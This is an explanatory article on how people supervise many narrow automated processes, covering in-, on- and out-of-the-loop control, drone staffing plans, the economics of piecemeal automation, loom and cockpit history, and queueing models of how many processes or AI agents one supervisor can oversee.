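# Human supervision of many narrow automated processes

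## What it means to supervise from on the loop

Human supervision of automated work means watching machines or programs that each do part of a job, answering their requests for help, and correcting their mistakes. Organisations usually automate a job one piece at a time, and somebody still has to look after the pieces and the gaps between them. Engineers have studied this arrangement since at least the 1970s, mostly in remote-controlled vehicles, industrial plants and aircraft. It has since spread to ordinary office work, where it is easiest to see.

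At a hypothetical mid-sized company, a clerk on the accounts desk makes sure suppliers get paid. One program reads incoming invoices and pulls out the supplier, date and amount. Another compares each invoice with the purchase order and delivery note. Others book the cost to a department, assemble the day's payments for the bank, and file the copies. Each is a narrow automated process, a program that does one bounded piece of a larger job and hands the rest back to people or other programs. The clerk is the supervisor, responsible for monitoring, answering and correcting them.

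Between nine and ten she does perhaps a dozen small things. The reading program cannot read a crumpled scan and puts it in her queue, so she types in the amount. The matching program reports 500 boxes invoiced against 480 delivered; she rings the warehouse, learns that the last 20 came a day late, and releases the invoice. Both are calls, meaning requests for help or a decision that a process sends to its supervisor. In a quiet minute she scrolls through the bookings and finds a laptop repair charged to office furniture. The booking program had sent no call, because nothing in its rules marked the entry as doubtful. This is a silent failure, an error that the process does not detect, and she caught it only because she happened to look. She rebooks the item, changes the rule, and goes back through last week's repairs, where she finds four more. Then the reading program freezes on a damaged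 attachment and she restarts it. At ten to ten the payment program shows her a batch of 86 transfers, which it holds until she presses a button to release them.

The clerk is in the loop with the payment program because it waits for her approval before acting. She is on the loop with the booking program because she monitors it and it acts unless she steps in. She is out of the loop with the filing program because nobody is in a position to stop it. These positions can change within minutes. The matching program passes most invoices while she watches, but it held the one with the missing boxes until she had dealt with it, so she was back in the loop during that call.

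The loop in these phrases is a control loop, the cycle in which something measures a state, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. A householder who feels cold and switches on the boiler is part of that cycle. One who sets a thermostat and glances at it now and then has moved outside it, and can still reach in. (The phrase "human in the loop" has other uses. In simulation it means that a real person takes part in the run, as in a flight simulator, and in machine learning it means that people help to correct a model while it is being built.)

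### Approval and veto

The distinction predates the terms for it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that a person operates from a distance. They set out a designer's choices on a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the machine performs the whole task without help or direction.

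Supervision changes from in the loop to on the loop between levels 5 and 6. The blog post *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* describes these levels in everyday language. At level 5, the computer picks an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6, it picks the action, tells the person, and carries it out unless the person objects in time.

Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a screen. The same computer proposes the same action to the same person, and there may even be one button in the same place. But if the supervisor doesn't respond, the work stops at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. A veto is therefore useful only if the notice arrives early enough for the supervisor to read it, judge it and act. Someone who gets two seconds' warning of a decision that takes a minute to understand is not supervising from on the loop, even if that is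 their assigned role.

Human-factors researchers call the arrangement at level 5 management by consent and the one at level 6 management by exception. Moving from consent to exception can save the supervisor time. Suppose the accounts desk receives 120 invoices in an hour and the clerk needs 20 seconds to check each one. Approving them all takes her 40 minutes. If the programs instead pass what they can and refer six to her, at two minutes each, she spends 12 minutes and saves 28. But any error in the other 114 invoices will go through unless she finds it in the time she has saved.

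Requiring consent also has a weakness, because a person can consent without checking anything. A clerk who approves 86 transfers with a single click, without looking at any of them, is still in the loop by the definition. The definition covers who must act before the process can continue, but not how much that person knows when they act, and people who watch a mostly reliable machine tend to know less than they think. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) records that researchers had already discussed intermediate levels of automation as a partial remedy, a way to keep operators involved and so reduce "out-of-the-loop" performance problems.

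### Supervisory control

Sheridan and Verplank did not expect their undersea robots to reach level 10 soon. Nobody then knew how to build a machine that could do one-of-a-kind jobs on the seabed by itself, and an unreliable machine under water is costly. They proposed adding modest computer help to the teleoperator and leaving at least the higher-level planning and decisions to people.

This division of labour is called supervisory control. In Sheridan's later textbook definition, from 1992, a computer closes a control loop by itself, through its own sensors and its own means of acting on the world, while one or more people program it from time to time and continually receive information from it. The computer therefore runs a fast inner loop within a slow outer loop run by the person. Being on the loop means working in the outer one.

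For remote vehicles, this solved the problem of signal delay. An operator who steers by hand over a slow link sees the result of each movement only after a delay, corrects too far, and then has to correct the correction. If the vehicle does its own fast steering, the delay no longer disrupts the steering and only limits how quickly the operator can assign tasks and find out whether they went well.

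Supervisory control takes two forms, both found in offices. In one, the process runs continuously while the supervisor checks and adjusts it from time to time, as the clerk does with the booking program. In the other, the process takes an instruction, carries it out, reports back and waits for the next. A software agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools toward a given goal, can be supervised in this second way. Someone gives it a task in the evening and reads the result in the morning.

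In either form, the machine handles the well-defined subtasks and the person handles whatever is unpredictable. This suits engineers, who can automate the part they understand and leave the rest to the supervisor, but it suits the supervisor less well. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in a survey of research needs, described a growing class of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An employer who sees how little these operators have to do will soon think of giving them more machines to look after, and the accounts clerk already has five.

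### From one aircraft to several

The phrase "on the loop" gained currency through the U.S. Air Force, whose *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) set out how the service meant to develop its drones. One of the plan's ten planning assumptions equates supervisory control with "man on the loop". A later section, on the path to autonomy, predicts that humans will increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", which it describes as "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Commanders would set the degree of autonomy by type and phase of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for people, and the humans monitoring the aircraft could override them or change the setting at any moment. The Air Force left political and military leaders to decide whether a machine might take lethal decisions at all, and who would answer for its mistakes.

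The plan does not resolve a difficulty in this vision. According to the same section, by 2047 technology will cut the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to millionths or billionths of a second, which is too fast for a person to veto a decision. A human monitor could still call off a mission or forbid the next strike, but whatever the plan called the role, the monitor would be out of the loop for any single decision.

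The U.S. Air Force was motivated by a shortage of pilots as well as by speed. It was about 100 pilots short for its medium and large drones and wanted more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. At the time it required one operator for each aircraft, and each drone could spend several hours a day flying between its base and the area it had to watch, when a pilot is of little use. The plan therefore called for multi-aircraft control, in which one pilot and four sensor operators, who work the cameras and other instruments, would use better displays and existing automation to handle up to four aircraft at once during "benign operations". Planners estimated that these changes, with the training and organisation to match, would cut the operators needed for transit by up to 40%. Because transit is the easiest part of the flight, the estimate is little evidence of what one pilot can manage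 over a battlefield.

The plan describes this near-term step as automation with "man in the loop". One pilot was to be responsible for several aircraft before the aircraft had much freedom to act alone. How many machines a person supervises and whether each machine waits for approval are separate choices, although efforts to save staff usually lead to both more machines per person and fewer approvals.

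Colonel Eric Mathewson, the head of the Air Force's drone task force, showed larger savings in the slides he used to present the plan two months later. Mathewson (2009) compared drones with harbour cranes. A conventional port needed four operators for each crane, and an automated one needed one operator for six cranes, a 24-fold gain. He then calculated how many pilots the Air Force would need to keep 50 patrols in the air.

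| Arrangement | How the total arises | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Current system, 2011 | 10 for each of 50 patrols, plus 70 for aircraft in transit | 570 |
| Multi-aircraft control, 2012 | 5 for each of 50 patrols, none extra for transit | 250 |
| Multi-aircraft control with half the patrols automated, no date set | 5 for each of 25 patrols, plus 25 to monitor the other 25 | 150 |

The blog post on the two loops credits the fall from 570 to 150 to the plan, but the figures are Mathewson's. (His slide gives the final saving as 64%, but a fall from 570 to 150 is 74%.) Ten pilots per patrol presumably reflects shifts, leave and round-the-clock flying, so that ten pilots on staff keep one at the controls. On that reading, five per patrol means one pilot on duty for two patrols, which agrees with the slide's two patrols per control station, and one per patrol, the figure for the automated half,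 means one pilot on duty for ten. Moving from one patrol per pilot on duty to two needed new control stations and some automated flying. Moving to ten needed aircraft that could carry out a patrol with hardly any help, and the slide lists the year for that step as "TBD".

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit* reported that the plan offered "concepts and possibilities" rather than specific solutions, and that the U.S. Air Force was still testing control of several aircraft by one pilot at a base in Nevada. Pilots were also a small share of the nearly 15,000 people the Air Force expected its drones to need. It expected to need about 1,650 pilots, compared with some 5,500 maintainers and 5,300 staff to process, analyse and pass on what the aircraft collected. The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance* reported that General William Fraser, then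 the vice chief of staff, told reporters that unmanned systems were unmanned in name only. Somebody still has to watch the video from a drone that flies itself, and there is more video to watch if one pilot keeps more aircraft in the air.

In a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, the human rights lawyer Bonnie Docherty set out the three terms in their usual form. A human in the loop must initiate the weapon's action, a human on the loop may abort it, and a human out of the loop takes no action. The Air Force had used the terms to describe how its operators' role was changing, whereas Human Rights Watch used them to ask how much control people would still have. Current arguments about oversight and the law use them in a sense closer to that of Human Rights Watch.

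The definitions specify who can stop which process, but a manager arranging the accounts desk or an air force staffing its control stations needs to know more. They need to know why automation so often comes in narrow pieces, such as five programs for one clerk's job, when a single program would seem to need less supervision. They also need to know how many processes one person can really oversee, since Mathewson got from one patrol to ten by multiplication. And because every move from consent to exception removes a check, they need a way to tell when a supervisor can safely drop it.

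## Why work is automated in small pieces

The accounts clerk has five programs because her job involves many different tasks. In one morning she reads documents, compares figures, phones a warehouse, decides whether an explanation is good enough and releases money. A program that does one of these tasks well may be useless for the next. Economists who study automation therefore treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a machine can do each one.

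*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gave this task-based account its best-known form. It defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the procedure well enough to program it. People do many such tasks without being able to explain how, and the paper's examples were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. Machines can now do both, but the reasoning has held up better than the examples because it only requires that machines be better at some of a job's tasks than at others.

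A machine can take over part of a job without doing everything the worker did. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work, although they cannot verify a signature or chat while counting out the money. Engineers can also make the task easier. Autor and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's 1960 observation that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. A program that misreads crumpled scans can process invoices reliably if suppliers send them in one electronic format, but it then does a narrower job than the clerk did, and somebody has to deal with the suppliers who still use paper.

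Their model relates routine and nonroutine work in one equation, Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β. Q is output, R is routine work by people, C is routine work by computers, N is nonroutine work by people, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters. The equation adds R and C, so a computer can replace a person in routine work one for one. It then multiplies routine by nonroutine work, so an increase in routine work makes each hour of nonroutine work more valuable. Suppose β is one half and the firm has 100 units of each kind of work, which gives an output of 100. If cheap computers raise routine work to 400 units, output doubles to 200 with the same nonroutine staff. With no nonroutine work, output is zero however many computers the firm buys. That result follows from the form of the equation, which the economists chose partly because it is easy to handle, so it doesn't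 prove that people are indispensable.

Autor and colleagues tested the model by combining American employment data for 1960 to 1998 with official descriptions of what each occupation involved. Routine work by people declined from the 1970s and nonroutine analytic and interactive work increased, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. The model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. These results are correlations, and Autor and colleagues say the ideal experiment would need two identical economies, only one of which got cheap computers.

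People also gain tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish the displacement of labour by machines from its reinstatement, which happens when new tasks appear that people do better. The clerk who corrects the booking program's rules did not have that task when she made the bookings herself. But reinstatement may not keep pace with displacement. Using industry-level data, they attribute the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

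### When a piece is worth automating

Many tasks that a machine could do stay with people because automating them would take more time than it saves. People have to build the program and supervise it. Each use also involves a handover, which is the passing of work, with the information it needs, between a process and a person or between two processes. A firm gains from automating a piece of work only if the labour time saved per use exceeds the building time per use plus the time for handover and supervision. In symbols, the condition is t > B/n + h + s, where t is the time a person takes to do the piece, B is the labour time needed to build the program, n is the number of times the firm will use it, and h and s are the minutes of handover and supervision per use.

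Suppose a clerk spends 60 minutes on an insurance claim, with 12 minutes for each of five pieces: reading the form, checking the policy, assessing the damage, calculating the payment and writing to the customer. When a program does one of these pieces, she spends one minute on handover and two on checking the result. The table counts handover as supervision and leaves out the build cost.

| Pieces automated | Minutes of the original work | Minutes of supervision | Total minutes | Claims in an eight-hour day |
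|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 60 | 8 |
| Three | 24 | 9 | 33 | 14.5 |
| Five | 0 | 15 | 15 | 32 |

Supervision takes up just over a quarter of her time when three pieces are automated, and all of it when all five are. She then makes 160 checks a day. She could get past 32 claims a day only with less handover or less checking, because faster programs would not help.

A firm may stop at three because of the time needed to build each program. Suppose each of the simpler programs takes 300 hours to build and saves nine minutes per claim. After 2,000 claims, it has saved as much time as it took to build. A program that assesses damage from photographs might take 1,500 hours and need 10,000 claims. An insurer that expects 5,000 claims over the program's life should build the simple ones and leave the assessment to the clerk, while a competitor that expects 50,000 should automate both.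 Neither would gain by dividing the work into very small pieces, since automating a three-minute piece saves nothing if handover and checking take three minutes.

The calculation should also include the time spent fixing errors that the check misses. If one automated piece in a hundred contains a silent failure that later takes five hours to fix, that adds an average of three minutes to every use and doubles the overhead. Managers tend to know the build cost quite well but have little idea how much time these errors add.

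Dividing a job can make it easier to automate, because a machine that repeats one step can be simple. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) give an example from nineteenth-century small arms production. One worker with hand tools turned and fitted one musket stock in a ten-hour day. Three workers who divided the tasks among specialised machines finished 125 to 150, or 40 to 50 times as many per worker. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the machines from that of the division of labour, and in practice the factory needed both.

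### Leftovers and islands

If designers automate every task they can, people are left to do the others. Specialists in work design call this leftover allocation. These tasks may have nothing in common except that a machine could not do them, and nobody has asked whether together they make a sensible job.

The cases left after automation are harder on average. If 90 out of 100 claims take five minutes each and the other ten take 50, automating the easy ones removes 90% of the cases but only 47% of the work, before counting the time spent supervising the automation. A manager who cuts staff by 90% will soon have a backlog. The remaining clerk learned the job on easy cases, which her replacement won't have.

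A task may also serve a purpose that its description leaves out. *Impacts of the Use of Machine Learning on Work Design* (Crowston and Bolici, 2020) gives the example of a computer support specialist, whose entry in the U.S. Department of Labor's database lists 16 tasks, including answering users' questions and overseeing the performance of the computer systems. If a program answers all the questions, the specialist no longer hears the complaints that show when a system has changed, and needs another way to find out. Someone must still recognise that there is a problem, collect the information for the program, explain its diagnosis to the user and carry out the repair. An earlier version of the paper, *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, concludes that automating tasks is not the same as automating work. The argument is conceptual, with examples from press articles in the earlier version,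 so it can help a manager know what to look for but not how often it happens.

Some of the leftover work exists only because of the automation. Engineers speak of "islands of automation" when automated pieces do not connect and people have to carry work between them. The insurer's program for reading claims might save each claim as a text file when the payment program accepts only a spreadsheet, so the clerk copies the numbers across. Crowston and Bolici describe such gaps using coordination theory, which studies how people manage tasks that depend on one another. Whatever one task produces for another must arrive in a usable form, at the right time and place. A person doing both tasks handles this without noticing, but if separate programs do them, the programs must be connected or a clerk must transfer the work.

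The cost condition helps explain why islands last. A connection that saves the one-minute handover and takes 100 hours to build must handle 6,000 claims before it saves as much time as it took to build. The simple programs on either side needed only 2,000, so an insurer with 5,000 claims is right to buy both programs and keep paying someone to copy numbers between them. Joining pieces into longer runs removes the copying, but it also removes the chance that the person copying will notice a wrong number.

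### Power looms

Cotton weaving has an unusually long record of piecemeal automation. Cloth is made of lengthwise threads, the warp, and a crosswise thread, the weft, which a shuttle carries back and forth on a bobbin. A handloom weaver raised and lowered the warp threads, sent the shuttle through, beat the new thread into place, let out more warp and wound up the cloth. The first power looms did all of this by themselves. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) traces what followed in American mills that made coarse cotton cloth.

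| Date of use in American mills | Operation automated |
|---|---|
| 1814 | The basic weaving motions, and stopping the loom when the shuttle was out of place |
| 1825 | Keeping the cloth at its full width |
| 1835 | Adjusting the tension of the warp |
| 1870s | Stopping the loom when the weft broke or ran out |
| From 1895 | Replacing an empty bobbin |
| From 1904 | Tying in a new warp |

Weavers kept the tasks that had not yet been automated. For most of the century they replaced empty bobbins, mended broken threads and dealt with jams, and at its end no invention yet helped with removing finished cloth or cleaning. Okazaki found the same division of work in Japanese silk weaving in the early twentieth century, where power looms took over the routine tasks and weavers concentrated on nonroutine ones such as stopping looms and supplying thread.

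Two of the inventions detected errors automatically. Before mills had the weft fork, a loom kept running after its weft broke, and the weaver might have to wind it back by hundreds of passes of the shuttle. The fork stopped the loom at once, which alerted the weaver. Bessen estimates that its effect on empty shuttles alone raised output per weaver by 31% but output per loom by only 7%, so it mainly helped the person supervising the looms. Inventors had produced weft forks by the 1830s, but most American mills didn't adopt them until about the 1870s.

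Meanwhile each weaver looked after more looms. The average was one handloom in 1810, 1.84 power looms at a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1835, 3.43 at the same mill in 1855, five or six at the mills surveyed in 1879, and 7.3 at three mills in 1901. Output per weaver-hour rose about 25-fold over the century. It would be natural to credit the inventions for all of this, but by Bessen's calculation they account for only about a doubling of looms per weaver, against an actual sevenfold rise. (He subtracts one percentage gain from another. Dividing the gain per weaver by the gain per loom gives a rise of only about a fifth, which strengthens his point.)

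Much of the difference arose in the middle decades, when mills adopted hardly any major inventions. Bessen studied the payroll of one Lowell weaving room, which had 144 looms throughout. In 1842, during a depression, the mill gave each weaver three looms instead of two. The weavers could not keep up, so the mill slowed the looms by about 15%. About 18 months later, the looms were back at their old speed and each produced about as much cloth as before, with a third fewer weavers per loom.

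Bessen's explanation is that the weavers had learned to anticipate stoppages, catch faults early and coordinate their movements between looms. Output per weaver-hour rose by about 80% over 20 years, and he found that better equipment could account for a gain of at most 7%. Some historians have argued that the weavers were simply working harder. Bessen replies that output would then have peaked in June and July 1842, when the weavers already had the third loom and the mill still paid the old rate per piece, but it did not clearly rise until early 1844. He allows that harder work may still have contributed, and payroll records don't show how tired the weavers were. In his 2012 article on the same subject, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, Bessen attributes much of the gain to better workers who spent less time monitoring their looms.

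This learning was an investment, so the cost condition must include it along with the cost of building the machine. The mill lost about 15% of a year's output per loom while its weavers adapted. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, found that the change would have been unprofitable earlier. By 1842 cloth had become cheaper relative to wages, so the lost output mattered less, and weavers were staying longer, so the mill had more time to benefit from their skill. Bessen also found that the change altered whom the mills hired. Before it, most weavers were literate farm girls who stayed only for a while. Afterwards the mills increasingly hired local residents, including illiterate and Irish workers, who learned more slowly but stayed longer.

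The weavers therefore became more skilled, though in different things. According to Bessen (2011), in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, mechanisation eliminated some tasks and the skills they required, but raised the return to skill on the remaining tasks, and weavers' wages eventually increased. Between 1835 and 1855, however, the hourly wage rose by less than 10%, while output per weaver-hour rose by about 80%. By early 1843 the Lowell mill had cut its piece rate by 28%. A weaver with three looms at full speed would then have earned about 8% more than she had with two, and one whose looms still ran 15% slower would have earned about 8% less.

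British weavers fared much worse. When power looms automated their work, profits and output boomed, but their wages collapsed and stayed low for decades, according to *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us about Technology and Work*, a summary of research by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. The British losses fell largely on handloom weavers, whom power looms replaced, while Lowell's payroll lists only the people the mill hired to tend power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive or with enough hiring in related sectors, and that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for a share of the gains. Learning to supervise seven looms made a weaver more valuable, but her employer still set the piece rate.

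### Airline cockpits

While mills gave each worker more machines, airlines reduced the crew of each aircraft. A long-haul airliner of the late 1940s might carry five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator, and a flight engineer who looked after the engines and the fuel, electrical and pressure systems. Radio operators left once pilots could easily talk to the ground themselves. Inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position from its own movements, replaced most navigators in the 1960s and 1970s. The flight engineer stayed longest. On the Boeing 767, which entered service in 1982, computers monitored the systems and showed warnings to the two pilots. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970 with a crew of three, and the 747-400 reduced this to two in 1989.

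The pilots took on whatever work the machines did not. They still had to enter the route into the navigation computer, notice if it was wrong, and decide what to do about engine warnings. Leftover allocation thus gave two pilots the remaining tasks from three other jobs. This worked because those tasks were small enough for them to manage on top of flying.

The timing depended on union demands as well as technology. Boeing had designed its 737 for two pilots in the 1960s, but some American airlines flew it with three for years because the pilots' union wanted a third. A presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people could safely fly the new generation of airliners, and the dispute then subsided. The date when flight engineers disappeared therefore does not always show when their work was automated.

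The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since examined whether the crew could shrink again. One proposal was for one pilot to fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and a more ambitious one was to have only one pilot on board. In research published in 2025, EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, even the first arrangement could not be convincingly shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The difficulties included a pilot falling ill or asleep, the resting pilot's grogginess on waking, and the loss of one pilot's check on the other.

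Removing the second pilot is different from the earlier steps. The navigator had a separate job that a machine could do. The second pilot can do everything the first does, and much of the value of having both is that each can catch the other's mistakes or take over. To remove one of them, engineers would have to automate supervision, including supervision of the remaining pilot. EASA's finding concerns present cockpits and does not rule out a future one that could do this.

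The histories of looms and cockpits show that employers can automate a job one function at a time over many decades, while the remaining work changes in content and difficulty. They do not show that it had to happen in that order, or how quickly it will happen elsewhere. They also leave out the machines that mills or airlines gave up because looking after them took too long. Errors in office work can also be harder to see than errors in weaving, since a wrongly assessed claim can look exactly like a correct one, while a broken thread leaves a visible flaw in the cloth. The way people supervise software agents today is better evidence about office work, though it covers only a few years.

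### Whole jobs at once

A critic could object that all this describes narrow machines, which firms no longer need to buy. A power loom could not keep the mill's accounts, but a general-purpose AI system can read a claim form, look up the policy, assess the photographs, calculate the payment and write the letter. Where nobody knows the rules, it can learn from examples. The insurer no longer pays for five separate programs, and the system itself carries information from one step to the next. On this view, work was automated in small pieces because machines were limited, and this will stop as the limits disappear.

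The objection holds for the build cost and most of the handovers. In the claim example, a single system needs one handover instead of five, which cuts the clerk's time from 15 minutes to 11. The other ten minutes are checks, which a more capable system does not automatically remove. If one four-minute check of the finished claim is good enough, the total falls to five minutes. If the clerk has to examine the damage assessment before she can judge the payment, she still has to check the work in pieces, even though one system did all of it.

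Permissions also divide the work. Many firms forbid the person who approves a payment to release it, so that one dishonest employee cannot do both. They have the same reason to stop one AI system from doing both, however good it is at each. Liability is another reason to pause a process for a human decision. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may have to explain who decided and on what grounds, which is easier if a named person made the decision at a known point. Crowston and Bolici add that machine-learning systems typically give probabilities instead of definite answers, and that many cannot explain a particular result in terms people understand, which makes it harder to rely on checking only the end product.

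Firms choose these divisions, however, and can change them. An insurer might reasonably let a system settle every claim under £200 without a check, because the occasional mistake would cost less than the clerk's time, but doing the same with a house fire would be rash. The reply to the objection is therefore weaker when errors are cheaper and easier to reverse. Between these extremes, its strength depends on whether somebody looking at the finished claim can tell that it is wrong. Arithmetic is easy to check at the end, but if the system has mistaken an old dent for a new one, the policy, the payment and the letter may all be consistent with each other.

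## How many automated processes one person can supervise

A supervisor's span of supervision is the number of processes she oversees at once. Two quantities give a first estimate of its upper limit. Neglect time is how long a process can run acceptably without human attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back to acceptable running. If each process runs for an hour by itself and then needs five minutes of her attention, she can attend to 12 others while one runs, so she can supervise 13 in total.

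Roboticists call this number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is IT / (NT + IT), where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. Fan-out (FO) is the inverse of that share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

In Olsen and Goodrich's model, a robot's effectiveness declines from the moment its user looks away, and neglect time ends when effectiveness drops below an acceptable threshold. A manager can therefore increase the nominal span by lowering the threshold. Slowing the robots also increases the span, because they take longer to reach their next obstacle, but each one then gets less done. The Lowell mill made this trade-off when it slowed its looms so that each weaver could tend three. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall,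 Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect time to work out how operators could use the time that more autonomous robots free up.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the formula with simulated robots. Groups of eight people raced for prize money to find ten targets in a maze. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured the average number moving at once. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 for robots that planned a way around them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots was 9.1. The controls were the same throughout, so the number of robots one person could keep moving depended heavily on the robots' abilities and the difficulty of the maze.

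Olsen and Wood also found two reasons the simple formula overestimates how many robots one person can supervise. They had first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck, but people stepped in earlier, because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to cope. Interaction time also grew with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood calculated it from the other two quantities, since they could not observe when someone was thinking about a particular robot. For the bouncing robots, it was about a third higher when more than four were active than the average when fewer than two were, probably because people spent longer monitoring the robots and switching between them. A manager who times a supervisor with one process will therefore underestimate how long she needs for each of ten.

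### Time spent waiting

The formula also assumes that each process needs help just when the supervisor is free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both delays in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on attack missions and had to change the plans as events required. The average wait was 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem.

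Including these waits lowered the predicted span by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the computer gave. The reduction was 36% under management by exception, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. It was 67% with a display that warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Operators using this display became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked drones that needed help immediately. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

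Their correction needs the waiting time as an input, but that time depends on the number of vehicles. Measurements with four drones do not show how long the waits would be with eight, so estimating those waits requires a model of the queue.

### The machine interference model

Factories had the same problem long before drones. One attendant looked after several machines, and a machine that stopped while she was repairing another had to wait. Engineers call this machine interference. Conny Palm and H. Ashcroft helped work out the mathematics around the middle of the twentieth century, and *A survey of the machine interference problem* (Haque and Armstrong, 2007) reviews two further decades of research.

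In the basic model, a process runs until it sends a call, then stops and waits its turn. It starts again once the supervisor has handled the call. Calls occur at random and independently of one another. Handling times vary, with many short and a few long. In this example, a process runs for an average of 60 minutes between calls, and a call takes an average of five minutes to handle.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
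|---|---|---|
| N | Number of processes | 6, then others |
| λ | Calls per minute from one running process | 1/60 |
| µ | Calls per minute that a busy supervisor completes | 1/5 |
| p(k) | Share of the time that exactly k processes are running | To be found |
| ρ | Share of the time that the supervisor is busy with calls | To be found |
| W | Average minutes a call waits before the supervisor starts on it | To be found |

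*Machine-repairmen problem*, a lecture note from Eindhoven University of Technology, derives the result by balancing stops against restarts. Over a long period, the number of running processes must fall from k to k − 1 as often as it rises from k − 1 to k. When k are running, any of them may call, so the number falls at the rate kλ. It rises at the rate µ, because the supervisor restarts one process at a time. Hence p(k) × kλ = p(k − 1) × µ, which gives

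p(k) = p(k − 1) × (µ/λ) / k

Here µ/λ is 12. With six processes, the state in which none is running has a weight of 1. Multiplying by 12/1, then 12/2, and so on up to 12/6 gives weights of 12, 72, 288, 864, 2,073.6 and 4,147.2 for one to six running processes. The seven weights add up to 7,457.8, so all six processes are running for 4,147.2 / 7,457.8, or 55.6%, of the time. The supervisor then has no calls to handle, so she is busy for the other 44.4%.

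*Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2001) derives the waiting time by counting calls in two ways. Each process runs for 60 minutes, waits for W minutes and is handled for five minutes, so N processes send N / (65 + W) calls per minute. The supervisor completes ρ/5 calls per minute. These two rates must be equal, so W = 5N/ρ − 65. For six processes, W is 30/0.444 − 65, or about 2.6 minutes. The same steps give the other rows.

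| Processes | Supervisor busy | Average wait (minutes) | Average number running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44% | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 70% | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 80% | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| 13 | 85% | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 99% | 36.0 | 11.9 |

The simple fan-out formula gave 13 processes. Sztrik derives the same formula and explains that it requires all runs to be the same length, and all calls too, so that 13 processes can take turns without any of them waiting. With random calls, an average of two of the 13 are waiting at any time. Adding seven more processes, for a total of 20, keeps fewer than two more running on average.

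The model does not set a limit on the number of processes, since that depends on what an idle process costs compared with an idle supervisor. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard the limit in this example is ten, though the 70% figure may not apply exactly to an accounts desk. In the model, adding a process never reduces the number running, so it leaves out the worst effect of overload. In *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) used the research literature to build a model in which the gains from adding vehicles shrink and eventually become losses.

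Average waits can mislead when a late answer is useless. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats their requests for human decisions as a queue. It considers human oversight too slow if the average wait is longer than the time in which an action can still be undone. An action that no operator can review in time does not go ahead. In the example, the ten-minute average wait with 12 processes would easily meet a 30-minute limit, but about one call in 15 would still be answered too late. With six processes, only about one in 240 would be.

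The formula in *SARC* also assumes that calls keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. This would be true of agents that set a question aside and keep working. Six such agents would wait five minutes on average for an answer, compared with 2.6 minutes for agents that stop while they wait. Twelve would send 12 calls an hour to someone who can handle at most 12, and the queue would grow without limit. Agents that stop while they wait get less done, but their queue cannot grow in this way.

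### What raises the span

One person can supervise more processes if calls are rarer or take less time to handle. Under simple fan-out, the two changes have the same effect, since doubling neglect time to 120 minutes or halving interaction time to two and a half minutes raises the span from 13 to 25. In the queue model, either change reduces the share of time a supervisor of 12 processes is busy from 80% to 47%. But faster handling reduces the average wait more, to 1.7 minutes compared with 3.4 for rarer calls, because each call ahead in the queue also takes half as long.

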